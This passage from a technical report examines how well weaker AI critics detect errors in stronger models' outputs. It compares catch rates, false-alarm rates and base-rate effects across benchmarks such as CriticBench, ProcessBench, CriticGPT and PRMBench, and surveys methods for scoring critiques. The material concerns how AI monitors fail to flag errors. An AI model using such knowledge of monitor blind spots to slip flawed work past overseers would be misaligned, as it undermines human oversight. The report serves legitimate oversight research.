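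Training the Qwen3 models to reason raised their accuracy by 35.4 points on average. It also made them better at critiquing other model families but worse at critiquing themselves. One reason may be that models trained to reason already check their work while answering, so they find little more when they check it again. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

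These averages don't separate the effect of model family from the effect of generator strength. The Qwen3 generators are strong and make few, subtle errors, while many generators in the other families are weaker, including small Llama models. Some of the apparent benefit of having a Qwen3 model check a different family could therefore come from checking weaker models. A clean test would hold the capability gap between critic and generator fixed and change only the family. No one has run that test with weaker critics, so choosing a critic from another family is a sensible default but not yet an established remedy.

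The gains were also larger for sudoku, 3-SAT and school mathematics than for science and general knowledge questions, which fits the earlier argument that checking a fact often takes the same knowledge as recalling it.

### What CriticBench found in 2024

An older benchmark gives some support to the idea that a weaker model can criticise a stronger one. *CRITICBENCH* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the Llama 2 family, on about 3,800 answers to questions from 15 datasets. Eight models from the LLaMA, Vicuna and GPT families wrote the answers, so both weaker and stronger critics judged the work of weaker and stronger models.

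Stronger models were better critics, and weaker models' answers were easier to judge, as in the later work. Surprisingly, some weaker models judged a stronger model's answers about as well as the stronger model judged its own, and sometimes better. But critics tend to do badly when checking their own answers, so matching the stronger model here is easier than it sounds.

The scoring also makes the result hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision and catch rate, and compared the models with random guessing, which scored 50.8. But 51.63% of the answers were wrong, so a critic that flagged every answer would have scored 68.1. Among models that saw worked examples in the prompt, only GPT-4 scored higher, at 86.0. GPT-3.5 scored 59.9. A weaker model could outscore a stronger one just by flagging more answers.

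The models of that time also flagged very different shares of answers as wrong depending on the prompt's wording. Vicuna-13b flagged 22% of the answers when asked for only a verdict, and 4.8% when asked to reason first.

### Whether newer models show the same patterns

Some 2026 evidence also indicates that weaker critics mainly miss errors. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared four smaller open models with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on model-written olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models accepted 13.3 percentage points more of the flawed proofs, while false-alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points. All the critics read the same proofs, so these figures compare weaker critics with stronger ones, not critics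 with the models that wrote the proofs.

The smaller models were also less consistent. Naik and colleagues asked for each verdict three times and counted how often all three agreed. The most consistent small model scored about 7.6 points below the least consistent frontier model. If a critic changes its verdict from run to run, a single run gives a noisy estimate of both rates.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests a weaker critic more directly. In one pairing, Gemini 3 Flash gave verdicts on 120 answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the stronger model, to ARC puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few example grids and applying it to a new one. The percentages work out to 75 right answers and 45 wrong ones. The critic caught 35 of the 45 errors, or 78%, and raised one false alarm. Missed errors outnumbered false alarms in every pairing. On ARC, nearly all the misses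 came from critics that accepted the answering model's rule and reran its examples without testing the rule on the new grid.

This is much better than Qwen2.5-72B's 17%, so a weaker critic doesn't always miss most of a stronger generator's errors. However, ARC puzzles are a favourable case because the critic can check a proposed rule against examples. The generator also failed on more than a third of the puzzles, which left plenty of errors to find.

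In other tests, critics show the opposite bias and reject far too many valid solutions. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check whether an AI agent had completed a task. The programs caught 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions but rejected 29.8% to 78.9% of valid ones, and even the best-ranked model, GPT-6 Astra, had this weakness. On tasks that change a system's state, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs accepted only 23% of valid solutions. The programs probably reject so many because, like the faulty software tests described earlier, they fail valid solutions that their writers didn't anticipate. The result therefore may not apply to a critic that reads one answer and explains its objection. The ranking also compares checkers with one another rather than with a generator.

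*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) compares critics on the same set of proofs and reports that false alarms were the most common error for every model. DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247 correct proofs, and GPT-5.2 rejected 12% of them. But the set had only 53 flawed proofs, so a critic with equal error rates on correct and flawed proofs would make nearly five false alarms for every miss. The error rates are more mixed than the counts. DeepSeek-Reasoner accepted 53% of the flawed proofs and o4-mini accepted 40%, while Gemini 3.1 accepted none.

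*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) suggests that using a weaker model can lower either precision or recall. Its system tries to prove programs correct or refute them, and was tested on 103 correct and 103 faulty programs. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the system's claims had 92% precision and 57% recall. Replacing that model with Claude Sonnet 4.6 mainly reduced recall, while replacing it with GPT-5 mini mainly reduced precision. Both replacements hurt the system's ability to confirm correct programs more than its ability to refute faulty ones, which may be because a single failing input is enough to refute a program.

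The 2026 tests therefore support the link between a critic's strength and its reliability, but they don't support a general rule about whether weaker critics tend to miss errors or invent them, so both rates need to be measured on the task in question.

### Stricter critics

Part of the variation comes from how readily a critic objects, which the prompt can change. Naik and colleagues tried one prompt that demands a strict check of each step. With it, most models missed almost no errors, but the critics rejected so many correct proofs that GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 points. The team's prompts developed specifically to find errors had false-alarm rates of up to 37.3%.

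*When Verification Fails* (2026) describes the effect of a stricter prompt as movement along a curve. The model catches more false claims and rejects more true ones, but it doesn't get better at telling them apart. Two critics with the same ability may therefore have quite different catch rates. Comparing them is fair only if they have the same false-alarm rate, or if one has both a higher catch rate and a lower false-alarm rate.

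*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) turns this into a target for a proof checker, which should have the highest possible catch rate while keeping its false-alarm rate below a set limit. The odds formula gives a way to choose the limit. If at least half the flags must be right and the generator errs 5% of the time, the false-alarm rate can be at most about a nineteenth of the catch rate. For a critic that catches 40% of errors, the limit is 2.1%.

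### Where balanced test sets mislead

Testing critics on a balanced set can make the wrong one look best, as well as overstate its precision. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested how well models spot fabricated or inaccurate citations. The bad citations came from several sources, including edited records and prompted models, so there is no single generator whose capability can be compared with the critic's. In their main test set, 54% of the citations were bad. The last column below shows precision recalculated for a collection in which 5% are bad.

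| Critic | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Precision, 54% bad | Precision, 5% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 92% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 87% | 23% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 71% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 61% | 6% |

On the test set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 catches nearly twice as many bad citations as Gemini 2.5 Pro at almost the same precision, but its advantage is less clear when bad citations are rarer. If 5% of citations were bad, Sonnet would find 46 of the 50 bad ones in every 1,000 and raise 153 false alarms, while Gemini would find 24 and raise 48. The better choice depends on whether anyone has time to check about 200 flags rather than 70. The real share of bad citations may be far below 5%. An audit that Kim and colleagues cite found fabricated citations in 53 of 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning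 conference. If 0.5% of citations were bad, even Gemini's precision would be under 5%.

Giving a critic tools doesn't necessarily make it more precise. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 look up citations in databases, its catch rate rose from 83.7% to 96.7%, but its false-alarm rate also rose, from 41.1% to 47.8%. The ratio between the two barely changed, so for any given error rate, its precision would be about the same with or without the databases. The model tended to flag a citation as soon as one search found no match.

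Balancing the right and wrong answers to each question can also make a critic look worse than it is. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. The generator gets 90% of its answers to the easy questions right, and the critic wrongly flags 5% of those right answers. On the hard questions, the generator's pass rate is 10% and the critic's false-alarm rate is 35%. In a test set with equal numbers of right answers to easy and hard questions, the overall false-alarm rate is 20%. In use, 90% of the right answers come from easy questions, so the rate is 8%. The sampling that Zhou and colleagues used is good for measuring how difficulty affects a critic, but predicting the false-alarm rate in deployment requires weighting the right answers by how often the generator produces them.

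Small balanced sets also contain too few right answers to measure a low false-alarm rate. Gemini 3 Flash raised one false alarm on 75 right answers, or 1.3%, but the 95% confidence interval extends to about 7%. If the catch rate stayed at 78% with a 95% accurate generator, precision would be 75% at the measured false-alarm rate and 36% at the upper limit. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 right answers with no false alarms. A strong generator can easily supply that many, but someone still has to confirm that they are right.

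## Checking whether a critique names the real error

A critic can be right that an answer is wrong and still give a false reason. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a faulty solution by Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to the problem of finding the whole number n from 0 to 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The second step correctly subtracts a full turn to get cos 208°. The third step changes this to cos(−28°) by using the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false because the two sides have opposite signs. The solution then reaches cos 28°, which gives n = 28 instead of the correct 152. Suppose a critic objects that "the third step is wrong because 180° − 208° is 28°, not −28°". This would count as a catch in the previous section, although the critic's arithmetic is false and anyone who followed it would still get 28.

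Critics often seem to reach the right verdict but write a poor critique. For *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people grade critiques from CriticBench, a 2024 benchmark that scores critics by their verdicts. The verdict was right in 81.3% of cases, but nearly a third of those critiques (26.0% of the total) were of low quality. Critiques with a wrong verdict were good more often than those with a right one (78% against 68%), so a right verdict did not indicate a good critique. CriticBench's answers came from models of mixed strength, so these figures don't isolate weaker critics.

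False reasons can change the decision about whether to use a critic. The critic in the first section's table raised 26 flags, 14 of them on wrong answers. If a third of those 14 flags had false reasons and were no longer counted as correct, precision would fall from 54% to 36%, just below the 37.5% needed to make showing its reports to an engineer worthwhile.

### Finding the first wrong step

The simplest test is to ask the critic which step goes wrong first and compare its answer with a human label. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) built such a test, BIG-Bench Mistake, in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. It contains 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 Unicorn wrote for five kinds of puzzle, including sorting words and closing brackets in the right order. In one solution, the model has to sort four words, but its fourth step leaves out "hypochlorite".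 The critic scores only if it names step 4. If a solution has no mistake, the critic must say so.

People without special knowledge agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 for perfect agreement, was at least 0.979 on the four tasks they labelled. GPT-4 scored highest of the five models tested, at 52.87% overall. PaLM 2 Unicorn scored at most 24.65% when checking its own solutions.

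Models trained to reason at length do much better. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) gives these scores for finding the first mistake:

| Task | GPT-4 | Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets | 17.1% | 56.5% | 88.7% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 65.6% | 82.7% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0% | 91.4% | 91.0% |
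| Tracking swapped objects | 62.3% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Sorting words | 35.0% | 59.2% | 64.3% |

Some of the improvement may come from reasoning before answering, which GPT-4 didn't do here. When Tyen and colleagues had GPT-4 reason about each step separately, it scored 90.67% on swapped objects, close to o3. But the same prompt cut its score on logical deduction to 10.33%. Models also rejected more of the sound solutions when they checked each step separately, as the earlier calculation for a 20-step solution suggests.

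None of the models in the table is a clear case of a weaker critic, because PaLM 2 Unicorn dates from 2023 and the newer models are probably stronger. The nearest case is PaLM 2 Otter, a much smaller model that Tyen and colleagues trained on four of the tasks and tested on the fifth. Otter found mistakes in Unicorn's solutions better than Unicorn did on four of the five tasks, for example 33.57% against 10.98% on brackets. However, that comparison used a prompt that asked Unicorn for the location straight away, and Otter did better on only three tasks when compared with Unicorn's best prompt for each. The two models are also compared by size rather than accuracy, so the capability gap is unknown.

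ProcessBench applies the same test to mathematics, with 3,400 solutions by 12 Qwen and Llama models to problems ranging from primary school to olympiad level. A critic's score is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty solutions in which it finds the first wrong step and the share of error-free solutions it accepts. In 2024, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 32.6, GPT-4o 61.9 and o1-mini 87.9. Small critics trained for the task have since improved. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 74.3 for a critic with 4 billion parameters and 75.8 for one with 14 billion, both still well below o1-mini. The scores pool solutions from generators with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, so they don't show how well a critic judges a stronger model's work.

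On hard problems, even experts have trouble agreeing where an error is. Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics, and gave them reference solutions because they hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem. The team still discarded about 30% of the solutions they checked, mostly because too few annotators agreed.

According to the labels, 3.5% of the solutions with the right final answer had a faulty step on the primary-school problems, and 51.8% did on the hardest set. A check of the final answer alone would label these solutions correct, so a valid objection to a faulty step could be counted as a false alarm.

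Noticing an error is much easier than locating it. *OPV* (2025) reports that most long-reasoning models now score above 90% on ProcessBench if they only have to notice that a solution contains an error, which it attributes to the elementary mistakes made by the older models that wrote the solutions. Zhang and colleagues tested a critic that saw only the steps up to the one it was judging. It located the first error in 49.2% of cases, put it in the wrong place in 37.6% and missed it in 13.2%, so when it objected, it blamed the wrong step 43% of the time. Letting it read the later steps cut the misplaced errors to 15.7%, largely because it stopped mistaking exploratory detours for errors.

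The Hard2Verify test of olympiad proofs has the critic judge every step. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) quotes a score of 85.8 for GPT-5 and reports 83.9 for GPT-5.4. The two scores came from different prompts, so GPT-5.4 isn't necessarily worse. GPT-5 also wrote some of the proofs. The best of the models trained specifically to score steps reached only 35 to 60. These step-scoring models are mostly much smaller than the models that wrote the proofs and are closer to the weaker critics this report covers, although the capability gaps are unknown.

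A location score ignores the critic's reason, so the false objection about 180° − 208° would get full marks. Location scores also work poorly for errors of omission, because people may disagree about which step of a proof should have included a missing case. An essay or a program may not have numbered steps.

### Having people rate the critique

A human reader can judge whether a critique gives the right reason for an error as well as the right location. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI used human ratings to test CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to comment on ChatGPT's code. Both models started from the same pre-trained model, so CriticGPT was not deliberately weaker than ChatGPT, although it received less further training.

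In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function that should open only files inside the directory /safedir. The code checks whether the file's path begins with "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that a directory with a similar name (/safedir2, for example) would also pass the check. It also complained that the function opens files only for reading, which the task doesn't forbid. The first comment identifies a real security hole and the second is a quibble, so a single mark for the whole critique would hide the difference between them.

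The study used two sets of bugs. For the first, contractors inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers and explained each one as if they had found it in code review. The study also asked them to check that a critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. This made the bugs subtler, but the catch rate on them is therefore for bugs deliberately selected to be difficult. The second set had natural bugs, from answers that a contractor had already marked down for a clear fault. These were easier for people to find and less severe than the inserted ones. Mahmud found the opposite for AI critics of chip designs, but a person had already noticed all of OpenAI's natural bugs.

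Raters saw four critiques of the same code side by side, without knowing who or what had written them. They scored each from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "unsure", on several questions:

- whether it pointed out the known bug
- whether it missed any clear and severe problem
- whether it contained a nitpick
- whether it contained an invented problem
- how concise it was
- how good it was overall compared with the others

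Raters agreed most about whether a critique included the known bug, and less about whether it invented problems, nitpicked or missed anything severe. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, but agreed more when they had a description of a known bug. Contractors tended to overrate their own critiques, so they never rated their own work in the evaluation.

On natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a contractor's in 62.8% of comparisons. McAleese and colleagues report a 69% confidence interval of 60.5% to 65.1%, and a 95% interval would run from about 58% to 67%. The preference rate doesn't mean that 63% of the critiques were right, because a rater may reasonably prefer a critique that finds a serious bug and invents another to one that finds nothing. CriticGPT invented problems and nitpicked much more often than the contractors, though less often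 than ChatGPT.

OpenAI could adjust the balance between missed and invented bugs with a search. The search forces the model to start a new comment by quoting some of the code, samples four continuations, keeps the two best drafts and repeats the process, for four rounds in all. This produces 28 drafts, and the search selects the one with the highest value of

reward score + length modifier × number of quoted passages.

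The reward score is a second model's prediction of how highly people would rate the critique. Raising the length modifier selects longer critiques, which include more of the real bugs but also more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would be best for training ChatGPT. Trębacz, who proposed the search, returned to the problem in the 2025 report on OpenAI's automated code reviewer. There, OpenAI accepted more missed bugs to get fewer false alarms. That reviewer isn't weaker than its generator either.

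Contractors could also start from CriticGPT's comments and keep, edit or delete them. These joint critiques were more comprehensive than those contractors wrote alone and contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's. They were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, so the contractors mainly helped by removing bad comments. Raters preferred the joint critiques to those of unaided contractors in 60.4% of comparisons on natural bugs.

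A rating can count only the problems that the rater knows about or can recognise. To look for missed errors, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated a "flawless" answer that low only 6% of the time. CriticGPT probably found errors that people had overlooked, but the 24% covers only answers that it had flagged, and a false critique may have persuaded some contractors. About three quarters of its flags revealed no problem that serious. CriticGPT was trained on code, but most of these answers weren't code.

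In one of the smaller experiments, critics pre-trained with less computing power, down to a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's, missed more of the inserted bugs. By a rough extrapolation, training a model specifically to critique reduced misses by about as much as 30 times more pre-training would have.

In the other experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a hard programming problem, without running the code. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic didn't significantly help them. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution, while the critic had only one attempt per critique. McAleese and colleagues suspect this difference in computation was the reason. A critic can therefore be at a disadvantage even against an equally strong generator if the generator gets many more attempts.

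### Matching claims to a list of known errors

MetaCritique, an automatic scoring method, splits a critique into single claims and compares them with a reference. This shows which parts of the critique are wrong, which an overall rating doesn't. Precision is the share of the critique's claims that are correct, and recall is the share of the reference points that the critique covers. A critique that makes four claims, three of them correct, and covers two of the five reference points has a precision of 75% and a recall of 40%. When the reference is a list of real errors, recall is the same as coverage.

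Precision at this level can be misleadingly high because a claim can be true without being useful. For example, "the second step subtracts 360°" correctly describes the cosine solution, and a critic could raise its precision by adding more descriptions like it. It therefore makes sense to count only claims that something is wrong.

Matching is harder, because two reviewers may describe the same fault in different words or at different levels of detail, and the reference list may be incomplete. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) encounters both problems with a system that looks for limitations in research papers. People wrote the papers, so there is no generator model and no capability gap. Its reference list has 1,905 limitations in 414 papers, about half from peer reviews and half from later papers that cite the originals. The test includes only limitations that the papers' authors didn't acknowledge.

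The system had a coverage of 36.1%, counting up to ten outputs per paper, and a precision of 40.3%. An audit of 100 outputs that matched nothing in the reference classed 40% as too specific to match, 27% as plausibly valid and only 13% as incorrect. If the other 59.7% of outputs were all unmatched and split the same way, counting the plausibly valid ones as correct would raise precision to 56%, and counting the overly specific ones as well would raise it to 80%. The definition of a match would then matter more than most differences between critics.

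Coverage has the opposite problem, because the critic may be unable to find some of the reference points. Some limitations in later papers became clear only with hindsight or from evidence outside the original paper, which the critic couldn't search for. The half drawn from peer reviews is a fairer test of what a reader could have found at the time.

Strict matching may lower a weaker critic's score more than a stronger critic's if the weaker one describes faults vaguely. "The argument about symmetry looks suspicious" helps locate the mistake in the cosine solution, but a strict matcher would reject it because it doesn't state which identity is false. Testers should set the matching rule in advance and have a person check a sample of the unmatched claims.

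### Scoring a critique by the correction it leads to

RealCritic avoids matching by judging critiques by the corrections they lead to. The model under test receives a question and a solution, then writes a critique and a corrected solution. Its score is the share of corrected solutions with the right final answer. The test covers five sets of mathematics problems and three of multiple-choice questions, all with known answers. Of the models tested, only o1-mini was trained to reason at length. It gained the most from critiquing other models' solutions and was the only one to improve when critiquing its own.

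This is probably the most practical test when the aim is to improve answers, but it measures the critic and the reviser together, and in RealCritic they are the same model. A weaker model might identify the false cosine identity but still fail to finish the problem, so the test would underrate it as an adviser to a stronger model. Giving its critique to the stronger model can overrate the critique, because a strong reviser can ignore a useless one and solve the question again. Tang and colleagues adjusted their prompt and added a check to catch models that wrote a new solution instead of critiquing the old one.

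Success is even easier on multiple-choice questions. If a question has four options and the critique only marks the chosen one as wrong, a reviser that guesses among the other three will be right a third of the time.

An experiment by Tyen and colleagues shows how much answers can improve without useful advice. PaLM 2 Unicorn went back to a step in its own faulty solution, wrote a different version of that step and continued from there. The step was either the labelled first mistake or one chosen at random. The table shows the share of wrong final answers that became right.

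| Task | Real location of the mistake | Random location |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% |

Random locations achieved between 29% and 59% of the improvement that the real ones did. A random choice is sometimes right by luck, and going back to any earlier step also gives the model another chance at the one it got wrong. The locations came from labels or chance and the model revised its own work, so this isn't a test of weaker critics. It does show why a correction score needs a control. A critique's contribution is roughly

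P(right after the real critique) − P(right after a dummy critique),

with the same reviser and the same wrong answers in both cases. The dummy could be a general request to check the work, or a critique written for a different problem. Without this comparison, a critic paired with a strong reviser gets the credit for the reviser's second attempt.

### What a model can detect and what it can explain

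A critic may detect that an answer is wrong but be unable to explain why. Saunders and colleagues proposed measuring this by comparing how well a model generates answers, tells good answers from bad ones, and critiques them. If its verdicts are much better than its critiques, the critiques leave out some of what it can detect. For example, a critic that rejects 60 of 100 wrong answers but names the real error in only 40 has a gap of 20 percentage points. Its verdicts might still help decide which answers to check, even if its explanations are too unreliable to act on.

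In some tasks, a program can check the whole explanation. In one task in the study, a model adds two six-digit numbers, and a critique has to name a wrong digit and give its correct value. If the model answers 1,505,629 for 505,579 + 900,050, the critique must say that the hundred-thousands digit should be 4. A critic is very unlikely to guess this correctly, whereas a guessed yes-or-no verdict has a 50% chance of being right.

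Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that larger models narrow the gap between judging whether an answer is flawed and stating the flaw in a critique. They suggest that even large models may detect faults that they don't state. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, and on most tasks they were better at critiquing their own answers, even though those answers were harder to critique. But the critic was as strong as the generator at every size. A weaker critic of a large model would face the same difficult answers with less ability to critique them.

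Model-written critiques also helped labellers find about 50% more faults in summaries, and most of the additional faults came directly from the model's suggestions. In summaries that people had written to be misleading, labellers with critiques found the intended flaws 50% more often.

In OpenAI's CriticGPT study, critiques also caught bugs that yes-or-no verdicts missed. OpenAI trained separate models to decide whether a program contained an inserted bug. In the tenth of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, McAleese and colleagues found that critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. Writing out a critique may help a model find the bug, or the training for verdicts may have worked poorly. Either way, a model's yes-or-no verdict isn't a reliable upper limit on what its critiques can find.

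### One critique scored four ways

The first four methods give quite different results for the false critique of the cosine solution, "the third step is wrong because 180° − 208° is 28°, not −28°". The table shows the ratings a careful rater would probably give.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| First wrong step | Full marks, because the third step is the first wrong one |
| Human rating | About 2 out of 7 for including the known error, and 7 out of 7 for containing an invented problem |
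| Single claims | Precision of 50% and coverage of 0% |
| Correction | Depends on the reviser |

The critique is right that the third step is wrong, but wrong that 180° − 208° is 28°. The reference would list one error, the claim that cos θ equals cos(180° − θ), which the critique doesn't mention. A lenient matcher might count "the third step is wrong" as identifying that error, which would raise coverage from 0% to 100%.

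A reviser that follows the critique changes −28° to 28° and still gets n = 28. A stronger reviser might recheck the third step, see that the identity is false, and use cos 208° = cos(360° − 208°) to get n = 152. A tester could check whether the critique's reason helped by giving the same reviser a dummy critique containing only "the third step is wrong". If the reviser succeeds just as often with the dummy, the reason didn't help.

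## Which kinds of error weaker critics find and miss

A critic that finds 60 of 100 real errors might do fairly well on every kind of error, or it might miss one kind completely. Suppose people list the 100 real errors in a batch of proofs and sort them into four types. A weaker critic then reads the proofs and makes 200 criticisms.

| Type of error | Real errors | Caught | Share caught | Criticisms made | Share of all criticisms |
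|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notation | 40 | 36 | 90% | 110 | 55% |
| Arithmetic | 25 | 20 | 80% | 50 | 25% |
| Misused rule | 15 | 4 | 27% | 40 | 20% |
| Missing case | 20 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 60% | 200 | 100% |

The critic catches 60% of errors overall but never catches a missing case. Most of its criticisms are about notation, where errors rarely make a proof wrong. If each error it caught corresponds to one criticism, only 4 of its 40 criticisms about misused rules were correct.

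The critic's overall catch rate would change with a generator that makes different mistakes. If 10 of the generator's 100 errors were in notation, 15 in arithmetic, 25 in the use of rules and 50 were missing cases, the same critic would catch about 28 of the 100. A tester who knows the catch rate for each type can do this calculation before switching generators. However, a stronger generator's errors may be harder to catch within each type.

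Testers should choose the error types before they run the critic. Otherwise someone could merge missing cases with arithmetic slips and report a catch rate of 44% for the combined type. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives a definition, the original text and an altered version for each type of inserted error, a format worth copying. For example, a numeric error changes a 2.25× speed-up in a paper's abstract to 2.5×, while the results still give 2.25×.

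A test also needs enough errors of each type. If a critic catches none of 20, its true catch rate could be as high as 14% (the 95% upper limit), and if it catches none of 5, the limit is 45%. A catch should count only if the critique names the error. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-5.4, when given the number of errors in the prompt, scored 0.99 out of 1 on a measure that only compares the number of reported errors with the real number. It scored 0.20 on a measure that matches its reports to the actual errors.

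Some critics miss whole types of error. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), a model checked a table of details that people had taken from research documents and then deliberately corrupted. It caught one of ten wrong publication dates and none of the 40 cells whose contents had been swapped with another row or column. It cited page numbers as the source of the swapped entries. People had filled in the table, so there is no capability gap between two models to report.

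### Types that are hard for critics in general

For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o insert several types of error into correct step-by-step mathematics solutions, then tested 25 models on judging each step. The scores below combine how well a critic recognises faulty steps with how well it recognises sound ones, so they are not the percentage of errors caught. Random guessing scores 50.

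| Critic | Redundant steps | Unsound steps | Missing conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 52.0 | 64.9 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 49.0 | 71.0 | 57.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 50.4 | 73.9 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 70.9 | 62.5 |
| o1-mini | 65.6 | 72.1 | 61.8 |
| People | 80.2 | 84.3 | 81.6 |

All five models did best on unsound steps, such as one that contradicts an earlier step or a known fact. They all did worse on missing conditions, perhaps because there is no false statement to point to. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the 7-billion one by less than three points on each type of error, so these weaknesses are not limited to small critics.

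The low scores on redundancy matter less because a redundant step doesn't make an answer wrong, and someone who only wants correct answers may prefer a critic that ignores it. This is another reason to consider error types separately, since a critic could raise an average that included redundancy by flagging style problems.

The benchmark's group averages can mislead. Song and colleagues' "sensitivity" group combines missing conditions, subtly altered statements and error-free alternative solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 60.3, 71.2 and 99.4 on these, for an average of 77.0. This is higher than its average on unsound steps, mainly because it accepts correct solutions.

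Small critics were biased in different directions. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of correct steps but flagged only 21.2% of faulty ones, while Skywork-PRM-7B accepted only 30.1% of correct steps and flagged 79.7% of faulty ones. GPT-4o was more balanced, at 82.9% and 58.2%, but it also wrote the errors, which may have helped or hurt its results. Song and colleagues tested o1-mini on only 394 of the 6,216 solutions. None of the results compares a critic with the model whose work it would supervise.

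### Where weaker critics fall further behind

The ReaLMistake data set has one of the few pairings in which the critic was measurably weaker than the generator. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, collected 900 answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B to three tasks and had experts label the naturally occurring errors. About 38% of GPT-4's answers were error-free, compared with 19% of Llama's.

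The table shows how Llama 2 70B and a later version of GPT-4 did as critics of GPT-4's answers. The false-alarm rates are approximate because they are calculated from the published catch rates and precisions, which are averages over four prompts.

| Task | Commonest error | Llama 2 70B: caught / false alarms | GPT-4: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a mathematics problem to order | Ignored an instruction | 75% / 46% | 60% / 12% |
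| Check a claim against a text | Misrepresented the text | 83% / 85% | 12% / 1% |
| Decide whether a question is answerable | Got a fact wrong | 79% / 69% | 13% / 3% |

Llama 2 70B, the weaker model, caught more errors than GPT-4 on every task, but when checking claims it flagged right answers as often as wrong ones. Its flags were most informative on the mathematics problems, where a critic can check the answer against each instruction. On the answerability task, both models had a balanced accuracy of about 55%, so neither could tell good answers from bad very well. Llama 2 70B objected to most answers there, while GPT-4 objected to almost none.

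Across all 12 critics tested, stronger models tended to have higher precision and lower catch rates. Kamoi and colleagues also found that the open models often gave wrong reasons even when their verdicts were right. The models are old, and the results don't include a separate catch rate for reasoning errors, because each task mixes its most common error with others and 22% to 26% of GPT-4's answers on each task contained faulty reasoning.

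*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures by error type. One model inserted errors into 74 research papers from eight fields, and another discarded edits that looked like typos or weren't really errors. Systems built on language models then reviewed the papers. A system was counted as catching an error only if its comment quoted the altered passage and a judge model decided that the comment explained the same error.

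The most successful system was OpenAIReview, from the Chicago Human+AI Lab, which reads a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary. The table compares its results when it used GPT-5.5 on 24 of the papers with its pooled results when it used four cheaper models on all 74. The cheaper models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Grok-4.1-Fast, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

| Inserted error | Example | GPT-5.5 | Cheaper models |
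|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Taking a p-value of 0.20 as strong evidence | 85.2% | At most 48.5% |
| False claim | Treating a higher prediction error as better | 83.3% | At most 48.6% |
| Reasoning | A proof that ignores x ≤ 0 | 70.0% | At most 54.4% |
| Local mathematical edit | A flipped sign | 47.3% | 39–56% |
| All | | 71.6% | 45.4% |

The published breakdown by error type for the cheaper models includes all 4,214 errors they caught but omits 970 of the 9,285 total errors. The models must have missed all 970, so the true catch rate for any type may be lower than the published rate. The range given for local edits covers every way of assigning the 970 errors to types.

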